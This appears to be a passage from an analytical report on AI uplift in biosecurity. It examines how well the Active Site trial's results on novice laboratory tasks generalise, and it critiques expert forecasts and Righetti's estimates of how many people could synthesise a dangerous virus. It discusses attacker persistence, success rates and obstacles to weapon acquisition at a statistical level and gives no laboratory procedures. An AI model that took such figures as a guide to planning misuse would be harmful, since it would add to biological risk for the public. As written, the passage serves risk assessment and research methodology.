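Active Site's result describes novices from the Boston area who spent the summer of 2025 in a well-equipped laboratory, and it would still have done so if the trial had tested 15,000 people instead of 153. A head count is about other people, usually in other places and at a later date. External validity is the extent to which a trial's result also holds for them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists four things that can differ between a trial and the situation outside it: the people, the setting, the treatment (here the AI system) and the outcome measured.

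Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial resemble each other, but not the population outside it, so it doesn't provide external validity. If the resulting error raises both groups' success rates by the same number of percentage points, it cancels out of the estimated number of additional people the AI makes capable. An error in only one rate changes that estimate.

### Who took part

Hong and colleagues found their participants through local universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Volunteers had to be adults with good English who were free for the whole study. Their average age was about 24, 81% were undergraduates and none had a doctorate. Besides the half who studied a biological subject, about a third studied another science or engineering. (The paper puts everyone else at 18% in the text, but a table lists only ten such people and nine whose field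 is missing.)

They also seem to have been better than average at reasoning. On a test of nonverbal reasoning with a population average of 100, the two groups averaged 115.5 and 114.4, higher than roughly five in six people score. Only 127 participants took the test, at the end of the trial, so the averages probably leave out most of those who quit. Of the characteristics the researchers examined, only reasoning clearly predicted success at cell culture. Participants who scored one standard deviation lower had about half the odds of succeeding.

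The success rates with and without AI are therefore both probably too high for the general public. They may be more accurate for people with science degrees, who presumably also score above average.

It is harder to tell whether the difference between the groups is also too high. Hong and colleagues checked whether the benefit of AI in cell culture varied with participants' reasoning, laboratory experience or experience with language models. They found no significant variation, but the check was weak. For each additional standard deviation of laboratory experience, the odds ratio for AI could have fallen by two-thirds or risen by a third. The researchers could not run the same check on the harder tasks because too few people succeeded at them.

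Participants also differ in motivation from the people they stand for. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, probably more than unpaid beginners would, but a person with a strong reason to succeed might try much harder than a student on a summer wage. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may change people's performance dramatically. The trial probably understates how often determined people would succeed, both with AI and without it, and nobody knows which rate it understates more.

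Participants weren't selected for skill with AI either, though all of them took the four-hour course. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used such tools would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about them. If so, practiced users would succeed with AI more often than the trial's participants did, and a head count based on the trial's rate would be too low. The trial's data don't support this idea. In cell culture, participants who reported more experience with language models gained less from them, if anything, though that result could easily be chance.

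Narrow samples like Active Site's are common in uplift studies. Romero-Severson and colleagues tested employees of a national laboratory, and ten people answered most of the questions in Zhang and colleagues' study. Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed recruited whoever was easy to reach. When the people of interest are criminals or terrorists, researchers can't recruit them and have to use students or professionals, who have different motives and constraints.

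### The setting

The next table compares the trial's conditions with those of someone working alone on a complete project of the same kind. The last column is inference, because nobody has run the trial under other conditions.

| Condition in the trial | Likely error in the success rates | Likely error in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped laboratory, with materials supplied | Too high | Unknown |
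| Separate, simplified tasks | Too high | Unknown |
| Eight weeks | Too low | Could go either way |
| No study outside sessions | Too low | Perhaps too large |
| No questions to other people | Too low | Perhaps too large |
| Models without safety filters | Too high with AI | Too large for people who face the filters |

Because of the first two conditions, multiplying the 5.2% or the 6.6% by a population's size gives the number of people who could do three exercises in a laboratory that somebody else built and stocked. The number who could build the laboratory and then do the whole job must be smaller, and Hong and colleagues warn against confusing the two numbers.

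The time limit has the opposite effect. Active Site describes the eight-week schedule as compressed, and participants had even less time for some tasks. They couldn't start on RNA measurement, for instance, until session 23 of 39. Given a year, more people in both groups would presumably have finished. The difference between the groups might have shrunk, because people without AI were slower at cell culture and could have caught up. It might also have grown, because more people in the AI group had reached the intermediate steps of most tasks and so had less left to do.

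Participants were not allowed to read about the tasks or practice the skills outside the sessions, whereas a real beginner could study a textbook every evening. This rule may have made AI look more useful than it is, since a tool that saves reading time helps most when people have little time to read.

The ban on outside help may have had a similar effect. Hong and colleagues blocked email, messaging and chat rooms to separate the effect of the AI from that of human advice. But many people know someone who has worked in a laboratory, or could take a course. If they can get good advice from a person, fewer of them need the AI to succeed. Some critics would therefore give both groups every tool that people realistically use and make AI the only difference. That would produce a more believable baseline, but the results would depend partly on whom each participant knew.

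### A snapshot of mid-2025

The models in the trial are now old. Rodriguez and colleagues got better advice from 2026 models, so the trial probably underestimates how often someone starting today would succeed with AI. Hong and colleagues also mention biology-specific models that make fewer errors in analyzing sequences and writing protocols, and they expect easier interfaces and links to laboratory automation. For these reasons, they caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

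Both AI models and people's skill at using them change over time. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that researchers and policymakers confuse how well people use an AI system now with how well they will use it over the next few years, after they have had time to learn. A trial measures the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the second. Another expert pointed out that the same group of people would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to language models.

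The baseline also changes over time, which can hide growth in the number of capable people. If researchers compared each new model with the free tools of the day, and those tools were nearly as good, every study would find little uplift even as the number of people able to do the task rose year after year. The same expert called this a "boiling frog" problem. Comparing a model with no AI, as Active Site did, avoids this problem, but fewer and fewer people face a choice between the two.

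In the METR post from February 2026, Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, says that nobody yet knows whether trials overall overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI on real biological work. He gives more attention to underestimation. A trial measures the combined effect of what the model can do and how well people use it, and many people are slow to learn. Other companies may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He still thinks the result shows that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

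His uncertainty seems right. The age of the models and the participants' limited practice with AI would make a head count too low, while the supplied laboratory and simplified tasks would make it too high as an estimate of how many people could complete a whole project. Nobody has measured any of these errors, so there is no reason to think they cancel out.

### More determined and better trained participants

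Some critics argue that researchers should test people who are more like serious attackers. They propose offering participants a substantial bonus for completing the tasks and training them in specific ways to use AI in a laboratory, such as asking it about photographs. Hong and colleagues also suggest stronger and more frequent training.

Paskov and colleagues note that incentives such as bonuses may imitate real motivation but also give the control group a reason to cheat. Active Site told its participants that they could withdraw and keep the pay they had earned. A bonus big enough to make people as determined as an attacker could make it hard for them to withdraw, and it might tempt them to take risks in the laboratory. An ethics board would probably object well before the bonus got that large.

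A study that trains people to get the most out of AI on hazardous work would itself add to the number of people with that skill. Active Site reduced this danger by using harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would show only how often determined, well-trained people succeed, which is useful for judging the worst case. Applying their success rate to everyone with a science degree would give far too high a number, unless all those people would put in the same effort and get the same training. The control group would also need equally good training in finding and using ordinary sources. Otherwise the trial would measure the combined effect of the training and the AI.

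Some critics want trials with experts instead of novices. Because experts differ so much, the critics suggest comparing each expert's work on two similar tasks, one with AI and one without. Righetti agrees that researchers should start piloting expert studies now, but expects them to be substantially harder because teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work would require closer oversight.

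### Carrying a result to another population

Statisticians have a standard way to apply a trial result to people who weren't in the trial. They divide the participants into types, using the characteristics that affect the result, and calculate the success rates with and without AI for each type. Then they average those rates again, giving each type the share it has in the target population instead of its share in the trial. Some invented rates show how much this can matter:

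| | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Percentage-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science students | 4% | 8% | 4 |
| Everyone else | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Trial, with 80% science students | 3.4% | 6.6% | 3.2 |
| Population, with 10% science students | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.4 |

Someone who applied the trial's difference directly to this population would count 32,000 additional capable people per million. The reweighted difference gives 4,000.

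The method requires researchers to measure every characteristic that changes the difference, both in the trial and in the population. This includes characteristics that affect only the baseline, because the same risk ratio adds more percentage points where the baseline is higher.

For reweighted trial results to apply to a wider population, the trial must have included every type of person in that population, since no weighting can represent people nobody tested. People of the same type must also respond the same way inside and outside the trial. Reweighting corrects only for who took part, so it can't correct for a supplied laboratory, an eight-week limit or an outdated model.

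Active Site's trial would meet few of these requirements. Far too few people completed the core tasks to estimate a separate success rate for each type of participant. The trial included no trained biologists, so reweighting cannot make its results represent them. Hong and colleagues did measure participants' confidence in their abilities and their perfectionism, which might be related to persistence. But the same measurements probably don't exist for a wider population, such as everyone in the United States with a science degree.

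No public uplift study appears to have extended its result to a real population in this way. Hong and colleagues come closest when they use their pooled model to predict results for a "hypothetical population" of newcomers who resemble the participants. That prediction accounts for chance in who enrolled, but not for ways in which the whole sample was unusual. Paskov and colleagues mention reweighting as a remedy when the two groups are unbalanced or people drop out. Reweighting for those reasons corrects the comparison within a trial but doesn't extend it to anyone else.

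A more modest approach is to measure different kinds of people separately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift for each relevant group and level of expertise instead of extrapolating from one. A lone individual may get information and help with troubleshooting but still lack practical skill, while an organized group can pool its members' skills and equipment. States may gain relatively less because they are already capable, though a small improvement in a state's capability could matter more. Reweighting would also require these separate results.

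*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to at least state whom a result covers, and offers a sentence for them to complete. For Active Site, it would read roughly as follows: over eight weeks, access to the leading models of mid-2025 changed the share of Boston-area novices who completed three core laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −9.9 to 6.9), compared with internet access alone. Extending the result to other people, tasks or models requires additional evidence, and a head count for a whole country goes well beyond what that sentence covers.

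### Cost and timing

When a trial tested models that are now old, the most direct remedy is to run a new trial. Righetti proposes running detailed trials about twice a year, and more often later. Companies would still use benchmarks to test each model before its release, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks were a good guide to what people can do.

Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, so they can't run a trial before every release. Active Site's participants needed eight weeks for the laboratory work alone, and four new leading models came out in that time. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models that participants had started with were at least seven months old. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a conflict between speed and rigor, because a careful study of a long task can take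 so long that both the AI and the question change before it ends.

Righetti considers money a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who can organize such a trial, though he expects later trials to take less time than the first. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between his figures for two well-known biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Researchers can rerun a benchmark, but not a trial, on every new model, though he points out that models now beat most benchmarks within months.

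He adds that most of the costs are fixed, so letting participants use one more model is easy. That is true if everyone can choose freely among the models, as in 2025, but the result then measures the models' combined effect. To measure one model's effect as precisely as Active Site measured the combined effect, researchers would need another group of about 75 people. They would also need another group of that size for each additional population they want to cover, such as technicians or people without any science education.

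Righetti has also suggested a continuous trial, in which new participants would keep joining as new models came out. This would shorten the wait for results but would require a permanent laboratory and staff.

A trial every six months also leaves new models in use for months before anyone has measured their effect on people. Righetti accepts this only if a company can reverse its decision and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. If a trial shows that a model makes many more people capable of the task, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards, but it can't do this for copies that people have downloaded and run themselves.

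## Expert forecasts where no measurement exists

Nobody has measured most of the success rates needed to count the additional people an AI system makes capable of a hazardous task. In 2025 Righetti knew of no public study of how well non-experts do laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues describe the few hands-on studies before theirs as small pilots, short studies, or both. Anyone who wanted a success rate for untrained people had to ask experts to estimate it.

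Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting and combining experts' estimates. High-risk industries also use it, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives nuclear power as a precedent. It would still be needed if more trials were run, because an uplift study can only measure systems that already exist, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out. Any figure for next year's models therefore has to come from judgment.

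### Estimates of who could succeed

The only explicit estimate Righetti found in earlier work comes from *The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse*, a 2024 report by Rose and colleagues for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Twelve experts put a novice's chance of success in the laboratory at 0 to 5% and a highly skilled person's at 55 to 75%. The range for novices is nearly useless for estimating how many could do the work, because it runs from none to 50,000 per million.

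*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey with more detailed questions. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They estimated how likely people with different levels of training would be to synthesize a known virus after a given amount of effort. According to Righetti, the median respondent gave someone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering a 0.8% chance after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. At those rates, a million such graduates would include 8,000 people capable of the task if given three months and 70,000 if given a year.

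Respondents also estimated how long people who wanted to do this would keep trying. They thought about 35% would last three months and about 5% a year. Righetti combined the two sets of answers into overall success rates of about 1% for the graduates and 11% for people with doctorates in laboratory biology. These rates depend on persistence as well as ability, because someone who could have succeeded in twelve months but would give up after four probably counts as a failure. By his calculation, people who would work for at least a year account for 63% of the graduates' predicted successes. He concludes that an AI would have to speed up novices a great deal to make much difference, since most would quit within six months.

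Answers from both the experts and the superforecasters spanned several orders of magnitude, which the medians don't show. A head count based on one respondent's success rate could therefore be hundreds of times larger than one based on another's. The eleven people who later reviewed Righetti's own head count disagreed widely too, and some of their ranges didn't overlap. The two studies' estimates for trained people are also far apart, at 55 to 75% in one and 11% in the other. Part of that gap may come from different definitions, since not everyone with a doctorate is highly skilled and the 11% allows for people giving up, but nobody knows how much.

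### Forecasts that depend on what AI can do

Williams and colleagues also asked about the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how 13 different AI capabilities would change it. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% without any such condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the organization that ran the survey, reports how the figure moved:

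| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| By early 2026, AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A test score is only indirect evidence that people can do a task, so a forecaster should find it less worrying than learning that half of all non-experts can do the task. The gap between the two figures is small and may be noise, or respondents may have taken an early test result as a sign that AI was progressing quickly in general.

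The risk forecasts also seem to depend only weakly on how many people are capable. If about 1% of science graduates can synthesize a virus today, raising the share of non-experts who can do so to half would multiply the number of capable people by at least 50, yet the forecast only quadruples. This could be reasonable if most of the existing risk comes from trained people or laboratory accidents, which the extra novices wouldn't change. But it means nobody can infer the number of capable people from a forecast of epidemics.

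Most respondents thought an AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

If experts had stuck to their conditional forecasts, they would have moved from 0.3% to about 1.5% on this news. As a rough check, the institute surveyed another group after August 2025, when o3's result was public. That group's median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups had different members, so this doesn't prove that anybody failed to update. Still, conditional forecasts may mostly reflect how alarming a scenario sounds before it happens.

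### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

Parry and colleagues ran the later survey before the results of Active Site's trial were known. Forecasters predicted the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. The survey is the best available check on this kind of judgment because those predictions can be compared with measured success rates.

| | Without AI | With AI | Percentage-point difference | Risk ratio |
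|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The forecasts are group medians, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

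The overall forecast for novices without AI was 12%, nearly twice the measured rate. But the trial's data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the forecast may have been a fair estimate of what such novices can do. The virologists' forecast of 30% was too high even allowing for that uncertainty. They expected far more of beginners than anyone else in the survey did, so they did not exaggerate how hard their own work is, even if specialists tend to.

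The forecasts of AI's effect did worse. Like the assumptions Hong and colleagues made when they planned the trial, they implied percentage-point gains above the trial's confidence interval, but risk ratios within the interval for the ratio. The overall medians implied 150,000 additional capable people per million, more than twice the most that is reasonably compatible with the trial's data. The virologists forecast the smallest risk ratio, but they applied it to a baseline of 30%, so they still predicted too many additional people.

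Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may be more useful here than knowledge of the field, though they warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which is only suggestive. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

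A bigger problem is that all these forecasts concern a single trial in which few people succeeded. Anyone who habitually gives low numbers would have done well, whether or not they understood why novices fail. The researchers scored people on 12 questions, but the answers all came from that one trial, so the questions are far from independent tests. If the next trial finds a high success rate, the ranking could easily reverse.

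Experts in the two surveys also erred in opposite directions. In the first, they underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test, and in the second, they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Assuming that experts are generally too worried or too relaxed about AI would not correct both errors.

### How the forecasters changed their minds

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters made notably larger cuts to their estimates of how many novices could complete a whole virus synthesis.

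The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. These appear to be the most recent published forecasts of this kind, and no published trial has tested them yet.

The forecasters agreed closely about 2026, with the middle half of the answers between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Parry and colleagues see the narrower spread on the resurvey as a sign that evidence builds consensus. That may be right, but the forecasters had just seen the same trial result and each other's answers, and may have settled near those numbers. The range also measures only how much the forecasters differed, not how unsure each of them was. Given the better advice that Rodriguez and colleagues got from 2026 models, 7% could well be too low.

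The median outbreak forecast rose to 1.3% when Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical trial in which half the novices with AI completed the core tasks. The forecast was 0.7% for a trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Here too, the predicted risk grew much more slowly than the success rate.

### Feedback and rare events

The main argument for asking experts for numbers is that nobody can check vague predictions or use them in a calculation. Righetti cites a description of much of the terrorism literature as "rather vague and imprecise predictions". A structured procedure can also limit some known faults of expert judgment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts discuss the evidence and give a best guess with a range, and the organizers then combine the answers. The range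 is partly meant to reduce the experts' overconfidence.

Critics reply that no procedure can make up for a lack of feedback. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, has pointed out that checking predictions of rare events against the past yields little information. If one person puts the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% and another puts it at 0.03%, there will almost certainly be no epidemic, and neither will learn whose estimate was closer. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Even that forecast could hardly be checked, because a single outcome can't show that a probability of 50% was wrong.

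This objection is strong against forecasts of epidemics but weaker against forecasts of success rates, which are used to estimate how many additional people become capable. Researchers can measure in one summer how many novices complete a set of laboratory tasks, and Active Site's result showed most of the forecasters that they had expected too much.

However, forecasters get less feedback as the tested task gets closer to the real one. If the median respondent to the 2025 survey was right that 0.8% of science graduates could synthesize a virus in three months, a trial with 76 of them would more likely than not have no successes, and forecasters would learn little from it. Researchers also have good reason to test only harmless stand-ins, so forecasters may never learn how well they judged the complete task.

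Secrecy makes the estimates harder to examine. Righetti cites the advice that forecasters should explain how they reached their numbers. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an earlier tournament with 169 participants, in which the organizers collected forecasts of catastrophic pathogens without written explanations because these might have contained hazardous information. The precaution was sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether a forecast rests on a good argument or a guess.

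There are also too few experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* consulted human experts about only one of its cyberattack scenarios and used language models to simulate the expert panel for the rest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes both concern about this substitute and a strong desire to find out whether it works. The simulated estimates can be coherent and plausible, but researchers have little ground truth to compare them with, and human experts disagree too much to provide a firm standard. Researchers could use Active Site's trial as one test by asking a language model the same 12 questions that the human forecasters answered, as long as the model had learned nothing from the published results.

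## A published estimate of how many people could do it

Only one detailed published study appears to convert a trial result into an estimate of how many people could do a hazardous task, and it relies heavily on expert judgment. In a 2025 report for GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy, Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could make a known dangerous virus without the backing of a state or a terrorist group. If a trial found that AI raised the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points, his estimate would rise to about 981,000.

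He multiplies the number of people in each of three groups (laboratory biology PhDs, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and others) by two rates. The first is the share who would succeed in a working laboratory. The second is the share of those successful people who would also get past practical obstacles outside it. The figures in this table come from the summary of his report, except for the last row, which is their product.

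| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success rate | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share who get past the obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Capable people | 20,000 | 66,000 | 66,000 |

The three products add up to about 152,000, well above the published total of 89,000, because that total comes from a simulation rather than from multiplying best guesses.

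Viruses differ greatly in how hard they are to make, and Righetti estimated how many people could make one of moderate difficulty. The estimate would be lower for a harder virus and higher for an easier one.

### How large the groups are

Righetti started with American statistics, which are unusually detailed, and scaled them up to the world.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
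|---|---|---|---|
| New people per year in the US | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| Years' worth of such people | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share who could pay for equipment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| World total as a multiple of the US | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Product | 87,000 | 23 million | 192 million |
| Figure in the model | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |

The working-age population contains about 45 years' worth of graduates, but universities awarded far fewer of these degrees in the 1980s than they do now, and laboratory skills go out of date. Righetti therefore counts only 16 years' worth of PhDs and 25 of science graduates. The multiple for the rest of the world is also lower than the ratio of populations, because the United States has about one twenty-fifth of the world's people but a much larger share of those with both the education and the money.

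He raised his estimate of the number of PhDs from about 100,000 to 150,000 after comparing it with private work by a biosecurity consulting firm. He doesn't publish that comparison, so readers can't check the change.

Some reviewers of his estimates thought the groups were too small. One saw no reason to leave out people over 65, and another comment was that people can borrow money for equipment. Enlarging the groups would probably matter much less than the uncertainty about success rates. The estimated number of science graduates ranges from 10 million to 40 million, a factor of four, while their estimated laboratory success rate ranges from 0.1% to 4%, a factor of 40.

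### How persistence enters the success rate

A group's success rate depends partly on how soon its members would give up. Righetti illustrates this with ten imaginary people. Eight would try for one month and have a 10% chance of success each, while two would try for three months and have a 50% chance each. On average, 1.8 of the ten would succeed. If AI let people do three months' work in one, all ten would have a 50% chance, and five would succeed on average. AI can therefore increase the number of capable people just by saving time, because it helps those who would otherwise have quit.

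For the model, he assumes that the number of people still trying halves each time the period doubles. Of those willing to spend at least one month, 32% would spend three, 16% six, 8% a year and 4% two years. He stops at two years because a science graduate who worked at it longer could have gotten a PhD.

Nobody has directly measured how long plotters persist before giving up. Righetti compared the 2025 expert survey with 13 past plots involving chemical, biological or similar weapons and 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives. He also looked at how soon people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. The results are roughly consistent, but the records of past plots may miss people who gave up after a few weeks, which would make plotters look more persistent than they are. The records also include people who stopped only because the police arrested them, which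 makes plotters look less persistent.

He then combined his persistence curve with the survey's median success rates for science graduates (0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year). On the curve, 16% of people would stop between three and six months, 8% would stop between six months and a year, and 8% would continue for at least a year. Multiplying each share by its success rate gives 0.13%, 0.28% and 0.56%, which add up to about 1%. The 68% who quit within three months add almost nothing to this total.

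The evidence for the other success rates is thinner. Righetti's 20% for PhDs lies between the 11% that the survey implied and the 55 to 75% that an earlier panel gave highly skilled people. He also checked his estimates with an engineering method for predicting human error. If an expert makes a mistake in 2% of routine actions and the work takes 100 actions, the chance of making no mistakes is 13%. If a novice makes mistakes four times as often, the chance is 0.02%, a fiftieth of the 1% in the model. Righetti gives this check little weight, partly because it treats each action as independent, which underestimates the chance of success.

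None of these methods gives a success rate for the 200 million people without science degrees. That rate is his own judgment, though this group accounts for nearly half of the increase in his AI scenario.

### Obstacles outside the laboratory

A person who could do the work in a well-equipped laboratory would still have to obtain materials, set up somewhere to work and avoid attracting attention. Laboratory trials usually leave out these obstacles, so Righetti included a separate rate to avoid counting people who would succeed only in a trial.

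To estimate it, he looked at how often terrorists had managed to acquire unconventional weapons, how often other plots had failed and how often people make mistakes in complex tasks. These comparisons suggested that about 20% of novices would succeed. He used a higher figure in the model because people who have already succeeded at difficult laboratory work are probably more capable than most.

The published figures for this rate, 67% for PhDs and 33% for everyone else, make sense only as the share of people who get through. A more detailed table labels them as success rates, and the text explains that PhDs should find the obstacles easier. The summary table confusingly labels them as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that PhDs fail twice as often as novices.

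The rate for people without PhDs also changes within the report, from 33% in the summary to 26% in later tables and 50% in the text. The 33% and 26% figures may be the average and the median of the same range, since Righetti puts the rate between 10% and 70%. The laboratory success rate for people without science degrees is 0.1% in some tables and 0.05% in another. The baseline total ranges from about 98,000 to 220,000, depending on which of these rates are used. GovAI's web summary also differs from the PDF, so anyone who quotes a number should check which version it came from.

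### Why the total is 89,000 and not 152,000

Righetti gave each input a best guess and a range, then combined the ranges using a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 100,000 runs, the simulation picked a random value for every input, favoring the more plausible values, and calculated the total number of capable people. The median total was 89,000, with a 90% credible interval from 23,000 to 405,000.

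The median is lower than the product of the best guesses because the ranges are lopsided. Suppose that the success rate among 20 million people is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.5% or 2.4%. The average rate is 1%, which gives 200,000 capable people. But the three rates give 20,000, 100,000 and 480,000 people, so the median is 100,000. The average is higher because one of the three possible numbers is very large.

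Righetti's best guess of 1% for science graduates is like the average in this example. His range runs from 0.1% to 4%, and the geometric mean of those endpoints is about 0.6%, so most runs would use a success rate below 1%. Most runs would also use values below his best guesses for the other laboratory success rates and the number of PhDs.

The median suits a reader who wants a number that the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and the average suits one who is calculating expected harm. Multiplying the best guesses in the table does not give the published median, and may not give the exact average, because the best guesses are rounded judgments.

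### What the trial would measure and what the author assumes

The rise to 981,000 is based on a result that no trial has produced. Righetti imagines a trial in which 100 science graduates each have three months, a budget and a basic laboratory to complete the whole laboratory task rather than separate exercises. One group would have the best AI available without refusals, and the control group would have the internet and AI models about as good as those of 2023. In the imagined result, AI would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%.

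That result would be evidence about science graduates, but Righetti also changes the rates for the other two groups. This table shows how much each change contributes, calculated by multiplying his best guesses.

| Group | Laboratory success rate | Basis for the change | Additional capable people | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 20% to 40% | Assumption | 20,000 | 1.6% |
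| Science graduates | 1% to 11% | Imagined trial | 660,000 | 51.8% |
| Others | 0.1% to 1% | Assumption | 594,000 | 46.6% |

Only about half of the increase therefore comes from the group that the trial would test. Almost all of the rest comes from people without science degrees, whose success rate rises tenfold. Righetti explains in a footnote that an AI able to help science graduates this much might also help PhDs, though less, so he doubles their rate. He gives no reason there for the tenfold rise among people without science degrees. They would plausibly benefit, but because they know less science, they might also be worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A second trial with participants from this group would do more to test the head count than a better estimate for PhDs, who hardly affect it.

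The best guesses total about 1.4 million, and the simulated median is lower than that total, as it was for the baseline. The credible interval runs from 206,000 to 4.87 million. Subtracting one published median from the other gives 892,000 additional capable people, although the difference between two medians isn't exactly the median of the differences.

The two intervals overlap between 206,000 and 405,000 because of uncertainty about things that affect both totals, such as how many people are in each group. The overlap doesn't mean that the AI might add nobody, because the scenario assumes that more people succeed with it.

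Even the half that rests on the imagined trial requires another assumption. Everyone in the trial would have three months and a financial reason to use them. In the model, two-thirds of people would quit before three months, yet Righetti raises the whole group's success rate to 11%. The 11% could still be about right, because people who continued beyond three months would succeed more often than the trial's participants. But he doesn't use his persistence curve to recalculate this rate, although he used it for the baseline.

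The trial would also be rather small for its purpose. If it had 50 people in each group, researchers would expect about five or six successes with AI and at most one without. Six against none would be statistically significant (p = 0.03), but five against none would just miss the usual threshold (p = 0.06). Righetti avoids this problem by asking forecasters to assume that another team has replicated the finding, but a real trial might not be replicated.

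Active Site's trial, on which Righetti was later a senior author, can't simply replace the imagined one. Hong and colleagues set separate exercises rather than the whole task, recruited mostly undergraduates and gave the control group no AI. Still, the trial's data are evidence against a gain of 10 percentage points with the models of mid-2025, and the whole task would have been harder than the exercises.

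The baseline estimate of 89,000 people who could succeed with ordinary tools may also be out of date, because the imagined control group uses models from 2023.

### What the reviewers estimated

Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters to review the model in March and April 2025. They included specialists in terrorism, biosecurity and statistics, and he chose experts whose published views differed. Each received a fee and was advised to spend about five hours on the task. They gave a range for every input, saw what the model implied, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. Afterward they read each other's reasoning and could change their answers.

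| | Baseline | AI scenario | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) | 11-fold |
| Median expert | 75,000 (20,000 to 238,000) | 350,000 (50,000 to 850,000) | 4.7-fold |

The baselines are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because reviewers had read an earlier draft with Righetti's own estimates and reasons, which may have influenced their answers. He acknowledges this and describes it as a tradeoff of giving people detailed information. The larger forecasting survey avoided the problem, but its respondents had less information.

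The expert reviewers' estimates for the AI scenario are much lower than Righetti's. His central head count is 981,000, and the top of the reviewers' typical range is 850,000. He describes their results as broadly similar to his own, with some slightly lower, which is fair for several of the model's other outputs but not for this one.

The experts were responding to the same imagined trial, so most of the disagreement must concern how to extrapolate from it to the real world. Ten percentage points of 20 million graduates is 2 million people who could do the laboratory work. If 33% of them overcame the practical obstacles, the figure used in the summary, 660,000 would be capable, nearly twice the median expert's total for all three groups. To arrive at the median total, an expert who accepted the trial's result must have counted fewer graduates, expected more of them to fail outside the laboratory,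 or doubted that the whole group would do as well as the participants.

The reviewers' comments give several reasons to be cautious about the estimate. One reviewer thought the cost of equipment and materials would limit how many people AI could make capable, whatever advice it gave. Another didn't expect an AI to solve the technical problems for someone working alone. But a third thought AI might have a stronger effect than others believed. With so few experts, replacing one or two could change the median a lot.

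### When one success makes another more likely

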